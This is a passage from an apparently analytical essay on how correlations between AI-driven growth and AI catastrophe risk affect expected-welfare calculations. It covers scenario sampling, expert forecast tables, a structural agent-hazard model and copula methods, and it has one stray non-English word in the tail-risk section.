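The first and last scenarios have similar extinction probabilities, but cornucopia is about ten times as likely in the last. If an analyst thinks these two scenarios are equally likely to be right and draws one at random, the draw with the lower p has the higher V, so the covariance is −0.006. If the analyst also draws whether a takeover happens, the covariance is +0.081. Expected welfare is about 1.19 either way, because the average V also rises from 1.42 to 1.53.

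The sign therefore depends on what a draw represents. If each draw fixes whether AI takes over, high growth goes with high risk. If each draw represents a whole worldview, it averages over outcomes with and without takeover. More people survive to live in abundance under a worldview that is optimistic about alignment, so higher expected gains from growth go with lower risk. An analyst has to specify what each draw represents before asking anyone to estimate the correlation.

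The positive link in the first kind of draw depends on the claim that explosive growth needs a takeover. If people could keep control of a very fast-growing economy, there would be worlds with high V and low p, and the link would weaken. Growiec and Prettner also leave out accidents and misuse by people. Including them would add some risk to the worlds without a takeover and further narrow the difference in risk.

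They also consider that fast growth could create danger more directly, through side effects such as pollution, new weapons or a loss of human purpose. In one version, the annual hazard rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. If the rate is zero at today's consumption and rises by 0.001 for each unit of log consumption, 50 years of 2% growth produce a total extinction risk of 2.5%, while 50 years of 10% growth produce 12%. Because growth itself causes this risk, better alignment would have to include noticing the side effects and acting on them.

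### When growth pays for safety

Richer societies can afford more protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a model in which new technology raises both potential consumption and the hazard rate, and people can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, such as by paying for safety measures or banning risky production. In their main simulation, doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving the share of potential output that people consume cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and kept its consumption unchanged would therefore halve its hazard.

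At first people consume everything, and the hazard rises with technology. As in Jones's model, the value of life rises relative to consumption as people get richer, so they give up a growing share of output and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern some economists see in pollution. In the simulation, technology grows 2% a year and the hazard is 0.1% a year today. The hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

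The sign is hard to determine because, in this simulation, faster growth goes with higher risk in the near term but lower risk over the whole future. Doubling the growth rate would raise the hazard ten years from now from 0.12% to about 0.15% a year. But society would spend half as long at each level of technology, which would at least halve the total hazard and raise the chance of long-run survival from 65% to at least 81%. Welfare calculations like the ones here depend on the risk over the whole future, so this model implies a negative link.

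That result holds only under several conditions. The coefficient of risk aversion, γ, must be greater than 1; otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast the economy grows. Policymakers also have to respond well to rising danger, and the acceleration has to speed up everything that affects risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. A large enough acceleration then reduces a fair chance of survival to zero. This is a serious problem for applying the result to AI, since AI capabilities could advance much faster than the institutions that have to control them.

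The sign of the link also depends on the type of risk. The results so far concern state risk, which comes from living with a dangerous technology, so getting through the dangerous period quickly helps. Transition risk comes from developing something new, and the one-time extinction probability p is closer to this second type. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate rise with the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, moving twice as fast doubles the hazard but halves the time, so the total risk doesn't change. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises a 15% extinction risk to 20.5%, before any change in policy. If ζ is 0.5, the risk falls to 10.9%. Nobody knows ζ for AI, but faster development may mean rushed testing, which is a reason to think ζ is above 1. That would make the link positive.

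In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth lowers risk below that rate and raises it above. If an analyst's growth draws fall on both sides, the covariance could be near zero even though growth and risk are strongly dependent. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the newer version from the business newsletter 2PM, presents the paper as a case against slowing down in general. But a positive risk-minimising rate can still be slower than AI's current pace. The commentary also quotes a passage in which faster growth raises transition risk when the hazard climbs more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

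Some evidence suggests that wealth makes societies safer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes correlational evidence that rich countries have put more weight on safety for decades, and gives the rise in spending on alternative energy research as one example. But those risks built up slowly and voters could see them, whereas AI may not give a society decades to get rich enough to care. According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher Thorstad objects that an earlier model by Aschenbrenner tied risk to consumption, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. Without the link to consumption, there is little reason to expect wealth to reduce them. The 2024 model answers part of this objection by tying the hazard to technology, but it still assumes that money can buy enough protection from any technology, which is the point in dispute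 for AI.

### When danger brings restrictions

Governments may restrict AI when it looks dangerous, and restrictions reduce growth. This can produce a negative link even if the technology itself has none. Suppose that in example A with independent draws, the government restricts AI whenever p is 28%, which cuts p to 18% and halves any growth gain. V in the dangerous combinations is then 1.0 or 1.2 instead of 1.0 or 1.4, while the two safe combinations don't change. The covariance falls from zero to −0.004, and expected welfare rises from 1.020 to 1.039.

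Whether the draws should include this reaction depends on the decision being analyzed. An analyst judging the restrictions themselves has to compare 1.039 with restrictions to 1.020 without them, and the draws for the second case must assume no restrictions. If those draws already include the government's expected reaction, the baseline is also 1.039, and the restrictions appear to achieve nothing. The analyst may even conclude that AI is safe enough to leave unrestricted, when the risk in the draws is low because they assume restrictions.

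For decisions that don't affect the restrictions, such as how much to spend on safety research, the model should still include the expected reaction, because it will happen whatever the analyst recommends. The model should also include companies' decisions to hold back unreliable products for commercial reasons, even when the analyst is judging a government restriction.

This mistake is easy to make with forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked people for all-things-considered forecasts of economic growth, which should already allow for the regulation those people expect. To judge a new rule, an analyst needs forecasts of growth and risk that assume the government does not adopt it.

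### The case for drawing them independently

An analyst might reasonably leave the two draws independent, because there is little data for estimating a correlation. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the probabilities at their four forks, and nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. The capability and alignment channels also push in opposite directions and may roughly cancel. Independence is easy to state and reproduce, and it leaves the analyst one fewer number to adjust to get a preferred result.

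There is a better argument for assuming independence than convenience. If the marginal distributions are fixed, expected welfare is linear in the covariance, so only the average covariance matters. Someone who thinks a correlation of +0.5 is exactly as likely as −0.5 gets the same expected welfare as someone who assumes zero. Independence is therefore the right calculation for an analyst who has no idea which way the link goes, even if that analyst is sure there is one.

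This only works if the ignorance is symmetric. In example A, an analyst who gives 60% to a correlation of +0.5 and 40% to −0.5 has an average correlation of 0.1. That lowers the margin in favour of developing AI from 0.020 to 0.017, a small change, but one that follows from the analyst's own beliefs. Complete ignorance about the sign is also hard to defend when the draws include worlds where AI stalls, because stalling keeps both growth and risk low. An analyst who draws V and p separately will sometimes get a world where AI is too weak to raise growth but strong enough to end humanity.

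## Sampling growth and risk from shared scenarios

An analyst can avoid such contradictory worlds by first drawing a level of AI progress, then drawing growth and risk from distributions for that level. This method is called joint scenario sampling. The analyst never has to choose a correlation, because it follows from answers to easier questions, such as how fast the economy would grow if AI progress were rapid.

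### Drawing the scenario first

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define a few scenarios for what AI will be able to do by some date, and give each a probability.
2. For each scenario, choose a distribution for the extinction probability p and another for the value of survival V.
3. Draw a scenario at random, using those probabilities.
4. Draw p and V from that scenario's distributions and calculate (1 − p)V.
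5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and average the results.

To measure the link's contribution, the analyst can shuffle the column of drawn values of p and recompute the average. Shuffling keeps both marginal distributions but breaks the link between the draws, so the difference between the two averages is the covariance, apart from sampling error.

Example A works this way if slow and rapid progress are equally likely. Suppose that under rapid progress there is an 80% chance that V is 1.4 and, independently, an 80% chance that p is 28%. Under slow progress both chances are 20%. Each value still comes up half the time overall. Rapid progress has an average p of 22.8% and an average V of 1.32, which give an expected welfare of 1.019. Slow progress has averages of 7.2% and 1.08, which give 1.002. Averaging the two scenarios gives 1.011, compared with 1.020 when V and p are independent overall.

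The correlation between p and V is only 0.36, even though the scenario predicts both fairly well. Each has a correlation of 0.6 with the scenario, so sharing it gives them a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6. For the correlation to reach the break-even value of 0.77, p and V would each have to take their high value about 94% of the time under rapid progress.

### The link between scenarios and the link within them

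The general rule is the law of total covariance. If S is the scenario,

Cov(p, V) = Cov(E[p | S], E[V | S]) + E[Cov(p, V | S)].

The first term is the covariance of the scenario averages. In example A, average p is 0.078 above or below its overall mean and average V is 0.12 above or below, so this term is 0.078 × 0.12 = 0.0094. The second term is the average covariance within scenarios, which is zero here because step 4 drew p and V independently.

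Growth and risk may not be independent within a scenario, since differences in alignment could link them negatively. With the probabilities above, the within-scenario covariance can range from −0.0042 to +0.0166, so the total can range from 0.005 to 0.026. An analyst can set the within-scenario term, which is easy to leave out by accident, with a copula. Another option is to define finer scenarios, such as rapid progress with good alignment and rapid progress with poor alignment. This moves covariance from the within-scenario term to the between-scenario term, but requires more forecasts.

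### Forecasts of growth and forecasts of catastrophe

Two sets of forecasts use nearly the same scenarios, one for growth and one for risk. For growth, Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
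- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how widely businesses adopt the technology, so forecasters had to judge that themselves.

The 69 economists in the main sample gave slow progress an average probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median forecasts of annual US GDP growth in 2045–2049 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.8% under moderate progress and 3.5% under rapid progress.

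In February 2026 the researchers gave a shorter version of the survey to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that answers new questions every month. The panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the median in the main sample. Some of the increase may reflect AI progress since the main survey began in October 2025, but the two samples also have different members. They differed less in their growth forecasts for each scenario.

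A few months later, the same panel forecast risk for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), estimating the probability of an AI-related catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

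Rapid progress multiplies the risk by more than twelve up to 2030 but by five over the century, probably because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. A world where progress is slow until then may still develop very powerful AI in the 2040s.

The two sets of forecasts fit together well enough for a rough calculation, but there are several problems:

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Extinction is only one such outcome, so the figures are upper limits on p.

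The institute's summary has no risk figure for moderate progress, which most groups consider the most likely scenario. It also has no figures for this question from the public or from superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

**The scenario probabilities are forecasts of a panel's judgement.** Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best overall match. A 14% answer for the rapid scenario therefore means a 14% chance that the panel would choose it, not a 14% chance that AI will have every ability it describes. Earlier LEAP waves asked forecasters to predict vote shares, meaning the percentage of panelists who would choose each scenario. Someone who is sure that 20% of the panel will choose rapid progress may think it has no chance of being the most popular choice.

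The risk forecasts probably allow for expected regulation, so they are a poor baseline for judging its effects. The median expert sees a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

### A worked example with the panel's numbers

The panel's February survey is the best match for the risk forecasts because the panel also made those forecasts. The next table lists the survey's median answers.

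| Group | Probability of slow / moderate / rapid | GDP growth in 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| All experts | 23.7% / 50.2% / 20.0% | 2.5% / 3.5% / 5.0% |
| Economists | 25% / 50% / 20% | 2.5% / 3.4% / 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 20% / 55% / 23% | 2.5% / 3.5% / 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | 25% / 51.4% / 15% | 2.7% / 3.4% / 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 26% / 54% / 15% | 2.4% / 2.8% / 3.4% |
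| General public | 28% / 49% / 20% | 2.8% / 3.6% / 5.0% |

Medians of separate answers may not add up to 100%, so the calculation rescales each group's probabilities so that they do. For every group, it uses the experts' risks by 2100, which are 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and it assumes 6% for moderate progress. For now, it counts every catastrophe as extinction.

Growth per person is GDP growth minus population growth of 0.5% a year, and the calculation of V assumes that it lasts forever. With Jones's logarithmic utility, his discount rate of 2% and growth of 2% a year without AI, each extra percentage point of growth adds 0.071 to V. For the experts as a whole, V is 1.00 under slow progress, 1.07 under moderate progress and 1.18 under rapid progress.

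| Group | Average p | Average V | Covariance | Expected welfare if independent | Expected welfare with the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 5.8% | 1.076 | 0.0016 | 1.013 | 1.012 |
| Economists | 5.8% | 1.056 | 0.0010 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| AI industry and policy experts | 6.1% | 1.099 | 0.0022 | 1.031 | 1.029 |
| Computer scientists | 5.6% | 1.075 | 0.0016 | 1.015 | 1.014 |
| Superforecasters | 5.5% | 1.020 | 0.0006 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
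| General public | 5.7% | 1.083 | 0.0015 | 1.021 | 1.020 |

The covariance is positive for every group, but it never changes expected welfare by more than about 0.002 and never reverses the decision. With a risk aversion of 2, the covariance for all experts falls to 0.0003, and developing AI is the worse choice for every group whether or not growth and risk are linked.

Several other assumptions matter far more, including the missing risk for moderate progress. Raising that risk from 2% to 10% would lower expected welfare for all experts from 1.035 to 0.989, enough to reverse the decision. The covariance would barely change, staying between 0.0015 and 0.0017, because V under moderate progress is close to the overall average.

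The growth rate without AI also matters. Karger and colleagues report that government and private sources typically forecast long-run US GDP growth of 1.7%, or about 1.2% per person. Replacing Jones's 2% with 1.2% raises every expected welfare figure by about 6%, which is enough to make developing AI the better choice even for superforecasters. The covariances also rise by about 6%, so they remain tiny.

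How deadly the catastrophes are matters just as much. If each one killed exactly 10% of people and reduced welfare by 10%, expected welfare for all experts would be 1.070 instead of 1.012, and the covariance would be a tenth as large. This scaling assumes that catastrophes are equally deadly in every scenario. If a tenth of the catastrophes under slow progress led to extinction, but half of those under rapid progress did, the extinction risks would be 0.2% and 5%. Rapid progress would then multiply the extinction risk by 25, even though it multiplies the risk of catastrophe by only five.

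Newer scenario probabilities would barely change the covariance. If rapid progress had a 60% probability, moderate progress 30% and slow progress 10%, the covariance for all experts would be 0.0017. Average p and average V would both rise, but uncertainty about which scenario will occur would stay about the same. If everyone became certain of rapid progress, the covariance between scenarios would fall to zero.

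If rapid progress brought Jones's 10% growth per person instead of 4.5%, the covariance would triple to 0.005. A quarter of the panel's AI industry and policy experts forecast something close to this, with GDP growth above 11% in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

Output may also be the wrong measure of welfare. Economists in the main sample expected average life satisfaction in 2050 to be 6.7 out of 10 under slow progress but 6.5 under rapid progress. If V followed those forecasts, the covariance would be slightly negative. Superforecasters expected 7.0 in every scenario, which would make the covariance zero.

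### How much correlation scenarios can carry

Growth forecasts vary much more within the scenarios than between them. In a variance decomposition by Karger and colleagues, differences between scenarios account for only 5.1% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029. The other 94.9% comes from uncertainty and disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress.

This limits the correlation that scenarios can produce on their own. If growth and risk are independent within each scenario, their covariance is at most the product of the standard deviations of their scenario averages. Dividing by the full standard deviations gives

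correlation ≤ √(share of growth variance between scenarios × share of risk variance between scenarios).

The second share can't exceed 1, so the correlation is at most √0.051, or about 0.23. Reaching that limit would require the scenario to determine risk completely. If only a quarter of the variance in risk lay between scenarios, the limit would be 0.11. Under logarithmic utility, V rises linearly with growth, so the same limits apply to V.

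The 5.1% comes from comparing only two scenarios. Respondents gave full ranges for their growth forecasts only under rapid progress and overall, so the researchers combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Any difference between those two therefore counts as variance within a scenario. The economists' median forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate progress. Treating those medians as averages and separating the two scenarios would raise the share to roughly 8.5% and the highest possible correlation to about 0.29.

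A low limit on the correlation does not mean that the total link is weak, because so much of the variance is within scenarios that even a slight correlation there could add as much covariance as the scenarios do. Economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s have a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points within scenarios, which is about 0.15 in V. If p has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points within scenarios, a correlation of 0.1 would add 0.0012 to the covariance, compared with the 0.0010 that the scenarios contribute for the panel's economists.

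### One person's beliefs and a whole panel's

The 5.1% also describes a pool of economists, so it may be wrong for any one of them. The pooled variance includes disagreement between economists, and the calculation averages each scenario over all of them. A single economist who expects a huge difference between slow and rapid progress has little effect on those averages.

To explain their method, Karger and colleagues describe an imaginary forecaster who gives rapid progress a 40% probability and expects growth of 8% in that case and 2% otherwise, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point in both cases. About 94% of this forecaster's variance in growth lies between scenarios, so the highest possible correlation is 0.97. Scenarios could therefore account for nearly all of the link between growth and extinction risk for this forecaster.

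Pooling can even reverse the sign. Suppose two forecasters both consider slow and rapid progress equally likely.

| Forecaster | Growth if slow | Risk if slow | Growth if rapid | Risk if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Pessimist | 1% | 11% | 3% | 15% |

Both forecasters believe that rapid progress brings more growth and more risk, so each believes the two are positively correlated. But the optimist expects more growth and less risk than the pessimist in either scenario. The law of total covariance applies here too, with the forecaster in place of the scenario. The covariance within each forecaster's beliefs averages +3 squared percentage points, and the covariance between their average forecasts is −5, so the pooled covariance is −2.

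The right figure depends on whose uncertainty the simulation represents. To describe what a typical expert believes, an analyst should use the covariance within each person's beliefs. An analyst who considers the optimist and the pessimist equally likely to be right should use the pooled figure, because their disagreement is part of the analyst's own uncertainty.

Published medians are not enough to calculate either covariance. The median growth forecast and the median risk forecast may come from different people, so combining them, as the worked example does, may produce a set of beliefs that no panelist holds. Because the same panel answered both surveys, researchers could match each panelist's growth forecasts to their risk forecasts and calculate both covariances.

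### Letting a growth model create the link

Scenarios reduce the range from slow to rapid progress to a few steps. A structural model instead calculates growth from its causes, such as investment in computers and the number of AI workers. If risk also depends on one of those causes, growth and risk are linked in every draw.

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, provides a suitable growth model but leaves out the risk. His report for the research organisation RAND compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI agents can replace human workers and researchers. The number of agents, N, is

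N = χ × stock of computing hardware,

where χ is the number of full-time AI workers that one unit of hardware can run. Agents add directly to the workforce and also do research, which raises productivity for everyone. Higher output then pays for more hardware, and therefore more agents.

Nobody knows the values of the AI parameters, so Sytsma gave each a wide range. The range for χ is 0.00001 to 0.01. One agent might do the work of one to ten people, and society might invest between 0.3% and 10% of GDP in computing hardware. He ran the model 1,000 times using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into 1,000 equally likely slices and draws one value from each. This covers the ranges more evenly than ordinary random draws, but it doesn't by itself make one parameter depend on another.

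Growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. The median for Agent World was lower, at 4.6%, because a few runs had explosive growth. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World, mainly because agents were few or not very productive. χ was the best predictor of the difference in growth, followed by investment in computing and agents' research productivity.

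Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and aligned, so p is zero in every run. He treats this as a way to measure the economic stakes and does not predict that it will happen. To add a risk, one could suppose that each agent brings some danger:

hazard rate in year t = k × N(t)^θ.

The constant k sets the overall level of the hazard, and θ sets how quickly the hazard rises with the number of agents. Summing the hazard over all years gives H, and p = 1 − e^(−H). A run with a high χ has more agents, which raise both growth and p, so the two are correlated even though no one chose a correlation.

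A small example shows the size of the effect. Sytsma finds that a 1% increase in the number of agents is associated, on average, with 0.03 percentage points more annual growth, so doubling their number adds about 2.1 points. In the example, the number of agents is equally likely to be half its central value, the central value or double it. θ is 1, and the central hazard is an invented 0.5% a year for 20 years. After 2045, the economy grows at the same rate as it would without AI. V again uses logarithmic utility.

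| Number of agents | Annual growth to 2045 | Hazard rate | p | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5% | 0.25% | 4.9% | 1.02 |
| Central | 4.6% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 1.07 |
| Double | 6.7% | 1.0% | 18.1% | 1.12 |

The covariance is 0.0022 and the correlation is about 0.99, because a single cause drives both growth and risk. In the full model, other parameters would weaken the correlation. For example, if each agent's productivity also varied, and independently moved growth up or down by another 2.1 points, the correlation would fall to 0.62. The covariance would stay at 0.0022, so the effect on expected welfare would be the same. This assumes that a more productive agent is no more dangerous. If danger also rises with each agent's productivity, the hazard should depend on the number of agents multiplied by their productivity, and the covariance would be larger.

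The choice of θ matters most in the extreme runs. The number of agents in Sytsma's simulations ranges from less than a tenth of the human population to thousands of times as many. If θ is 1, a thousand times the central number of agents raises the hazard from 0.5% to 500% a year, and extinction is practically certain. The runs with the highest growth would then add almost nothing to expected welfare. If θ is 0.25, the same increase raises the hazard to only 2.8% a year, which gives a 43% risk over 20 years. There are no data to tell these values apart, so anyone using the structural model has to guess θ instead of the correlation.

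Changing θ also changes the average risk. To isolate the link, an analyst has to adjust k each time to keep average p the same, perhaps at a level taken from expert forecasts. The model also needs an assumption about the hazard after 2045. If the agents remain dangerous, a calculation that stops in 2045 counts only part of the risk. If the danger comes mainly from introducing new kinds of agents, the hazard should depend on how fast the agents' number or abilities are growing. It could then fall once growth slows, even with billions of agents at work.

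## Linking the two draws with a copula

A copula lets an analyst choose how the draws of the extinction probability p and the value of survival V depend on each other without changing the distribution of either. This can suit an analyst who already has a good distribution for each and doesn't want to derive the link from scenarios or a growth model.

In example B, the extinction probability is drawn uniformly from 0% to 30%, and V is drawn uniformly from 1.0 to 1.4. The averages are 15% and 1.2, as in example A, so expected welfare is again 1.020 if the two draws are independent.

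### Sklar's theorem

The percentile of a draw is the share of its distribution that lies at or below it. In example B, a risk of 24% is at the 80th percentile and a V of 1.1 is at the 25th. Percentiles of a continuous quantity are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever its marginal distribution, so they contain no information about that distribution. A copula is a joint distribution of percentiles. It specifies, for example, how often risk and V are both in their top tenths.

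Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that any joint distribution can be written as

P(p ≤ x and V ≤ y) = C(F(x), H(y)),

where F(x) is the percentile of x in the distribution of p, H(y) is the percentile of y in the distribution of V, and C is the copula. The theorem also works in the other direction, as Torre, Marelli and colleagues (2018), in *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies*, explain. Any copula can be combined with any two marginal distributions, and the result is a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals. An analyst can therefore take p from a survey of AI researchers and V from a growth model, and then try one link after another without disturbing either.

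If p and V are continuous, each joint distribution has only one copula. In example A, where each takes two values, many copulas give the same joint distribution. Only C(0.5, 0.5) matters there, because it determines how often the low risk and the low V are drawn together.

### The Gaussian copula, step by step

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which links percentiles in the way that two correlated normal variables are linked. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommended it for cases where the marginals and the correlations both come from expert judgement. Its single parameter, r, lies between −1 and 1. With r = 0.7, one draw in example B works like this:

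1. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, say 1.0 and −0.5.
2. Keep the first and mix it into the second: 0.7 × 1.0 + √(1 − 0.7²) × (−0.5) = 0.343. The square root keeps the spread of the mixed number at 1.
3. Convert both to percentiles of the standard normal distribution. Here 1.0 is at the 84th percentile and 0.343 is at the 63rd.
4. Read off the values at those percentiles. V is 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.84 = 1.34, and p is 30% × 0.63 = 19%.
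5. Calculate (1 − p)V, which is 1.08.

Averaged over many draws, expected welfare is about 1.013. In this case there is also an exact answer. The rank correlation (Spearman's version, which is the ordinary correlation between the percentiles) is

(6/π) × arcsin(r/2) = (6/π) × arcsin(0.35) ≈ 0.68.

Because both marginals are uniform, the ordinary correlation between p and V is also 0.68. The product of their standard deviations is 0.01, so the covariance is 0.0068 and expected welfare falls from 1.020 to 1.013. This correlation removes about a third of the advantage of developing AI. Even perfect positive dependence would leave expected welfare at 1.010, so the correlation could not remove the whole advantage.

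### Reordering draws that already exist

Sometimes there is no formula for converting a percentile into a value, for example when the values of V are the output of 1,000 runs of a growth model. In 1982, Iman and Conover proposed a method for such cases that keeps the drawn values and changes only their order.

Mainik (2015), in *Risk aggregation with empirical margins*, describes how it works. The analyst draws a sample from the chosen copula, notes the rank of each number within its column, and then rearranges the columns of p and V to have the same ranks. The four draws used earlier are enough to try it. Suppose the copula sample has the ranks (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (3, 4). The second-lowest V then goes with the lowest p, and so on:

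| Rank of V | Rank of p | V | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 24% |

With a rank correlation of 0.6, expected welfare is 1.338, compared with 1.35 under independence. This method keeps every value of p and V, so it cannot shift the marginals.

A simpler source of ranks can replace the copula sample. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) shuffles one list of scores separately for each column, mixes the columns to reach a target correlation, and copies the resulting order. The paper describes the result as close to the target but not exact, so the analyst should check the rank correlation of the reordered columns.

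Iman and Conover reordered samples to control rank correlations, and later work found that the reordering reproduces the whole copula of the sample that supplies the ranks. Mainik studied results that rise with both inputs and proved that their estimated distribution converges at the usual Monte Carlo rate for a Gaussian copula with r of zero or above. For a negative r, the best proven rate is slightly slower. Expected welfare rises with V and with the chance of survival, 1 − p. A positive correlation between p and V makes the correlation between 1 − p and V negative, so the slower proven rate applies.

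### The same rank correlation with different extremes

A single number cannot fully describe how p and V depend on each other. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, compares two independent draws of the pair. It is the probability that the draw with the higher p also has the higher V, minus the probability that it has the lower V. Copulas with the same tau can differ greatly in how often extreme values of p and V occur together.

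The Clayton copula is a useful contrast to the Gaussian. Zhang and Shields (2018), in *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence*, give its formula and its tau:

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with tau = θ/(θ + 2).

The Clayton copula ties low values together much more tightly than high ones. With a parameter θ of 2, tau is 0.5, and the chance that both quantities are in their lowest tenth is (100 + 100 − 1)^(−1/2), or 7.1%, compared with 1% under independence. Replacing each percentile u with 1 − u gives the survival Clayton copula, which ties high values together instead.

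The ordinary Clayton fits better if the main reason for a positive link is that AI progress may stall, leaving both growth and risk low. The survival Clayton fits better if the main reason is that abundance and extinction both follow from AI taking over society's decisions.

The table compares them with a Gaussian copula that also has a tau of 0.5, which requires r = 0.71. The last column keeps the distribution of p from example B but gives V a long upper tail. The growth gain G still averages 0.2, but half the draws are below 0.065 and one in a hundred is above 2.1. (G is lognormal, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5.)

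| Link | Both in top tenth | Both in top hundredth | Expected welfare, example B | Expected welfare, long-tailed V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.01% | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| Clayton, θ = 2 | 2.5% | 0.03% | 1.013 | 1.008 |
| Gaussian, r = 0.71 | 4.7% | 0.27% | 1.013 | 1.004 |
| Survival Clayton, θ = 2 | 7.1% | 0.71% | 1.013 | 1.001 |
| Perfect positive | 10% | 1% | 1.010 | 0.999 |

In example B, the three copulas with a tau of 0.5 give the same expected welfare to three decimals. No value of V is far from the average, so it hardly matters whether the link is stronger among high draws or low draws. With the long-tailed V, a few draws supply much of the average growth gain, so expected welfare depends on how dangerous those draws are. The choice of copula then changes expected welfare by 0.007, about as much as linking the draws at all changes it in example B.

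The copula matters most when p has a long upper tail as well. Suppose V is 1 in 99% of draws and 21 in the other 1%, and p is 10% in 99% of draws and 90% in the other 1%. If V and p are independent, expected welfare is 1.070. The Gaussian copula lowers it to 1.028 and the survival Clayton copula to 0.959, so two analysts who agree on both marginals and on Kendall's tau but use different copulas would make opposite decisions.

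V can reach 21 only if utility keeps rising steeply with wealth or growth brings a very large number of extra years of life. If growth brings only extra consumption and risk aversion is 2, the ceiling on utility prevents V from getting that high, and the choice of copula makes little difference.

These copulas differ in their tail dependence. Upper tail dependence is the chance that p is in its top x%, given that V is in its top x%, as x shrinks towards zero. For the survival Clayton with θ = 2, it is 2^(−1/2), or 71%. For the Gaussian, it is zero at any r below 1, as Torre and colleagues note. Joint extremes still need not be rare under a Gaussian copula at the levels people usually report. With r = 0.71, when V is in its top tenth, p is also in its top tenth 47% of the time. This falls to 27% for the top hundredth and keeps falling further into the tail.

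### Tail risks can move the other way

The choice of copula can change some of the other results that many analyses report, even when it doesn't change expected welfare. In example B, the机会 that p exceeds 27% and V exceeds 1.36 is 2.5% under the Clayton copula and 7.1% under the survival Clayton. A government deciding how closely to watch the most productive systems would want to know which copula is right.

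If p and V are independent, 22% of the draws in example B have an expected welfare below 0.9. With a Gaussian copula and r = 0.7, only about 7% do, because high risks now mostly come with a high V, which partly offsets them. A positive link thus makes the worst draws less common even though it lowers the average, so someone who saw only the lower tail of the results would think the link improves welfare.

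Two engineering studies show that assuming the wrong copula can bias a model's results. Torre and colleagues modelled two truss structures under loads whose extremes tended to coincide. Assuming a Gaussian copula gave wrong estimates of the chance of failure, and a better estimation method did not help, because the error was in the inputs. Zhang and Shields found a similar bias for the properties of a glass-fibre composite. In both studies, the researchers had data from which to find a better copula. *Quadratic Point Estimate Method for Uncertainty Quantification with Dependent Non-Gaussian Inputs* (Ko and Papakonstantinou, 2026) distinguishes that situation from one where only the marginals and correlations are known. For AI, even the correlation is a guess, so it makes sense to run the analysis with several copulas and see whether the decision changes.

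### The warning from credit markets

The Gaussian copula has a bad reputation because banks and rating agencies used it before 2008 to value securities backed by pools of loans. The pools were cut into layers, and investors in the safest layer lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted together, so the layer's value depended on a joint extreme. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers defaulted together far more often than the models had allowed for, and investors in layers with top credit ratings suffered heavy losses.

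Critics blamed the copula's lack of tail dependence. Its defenders reply that much of the fault lay in how people used it. Analysts often summarised a whole pool with a single correlation estimated from calm years, and because the calculation was easy, they trusted the results more than the data justified.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) supports part of this reply with a simulation of how often every adviser on a panel is wrong. It uses a Gaussian copula with one shared factor, the same structure as the standard credit model. The chance that all the advisers are wrong is about 5 in 100 million if they are independent, about 0.05% if the underlying normal variables have a correlation of 0.2, and about 1.5% if the correlation is 0.5. A Gaussian copula can therefore produce frequent joint failures if its parameter is high enough, and raising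 the parameter from 0.2 to 0.5 makes them thirty times as common. A bank that used 0.2 when the true value was 0.5 would have badly underestimated joint defaults even if the copula had the right shape.

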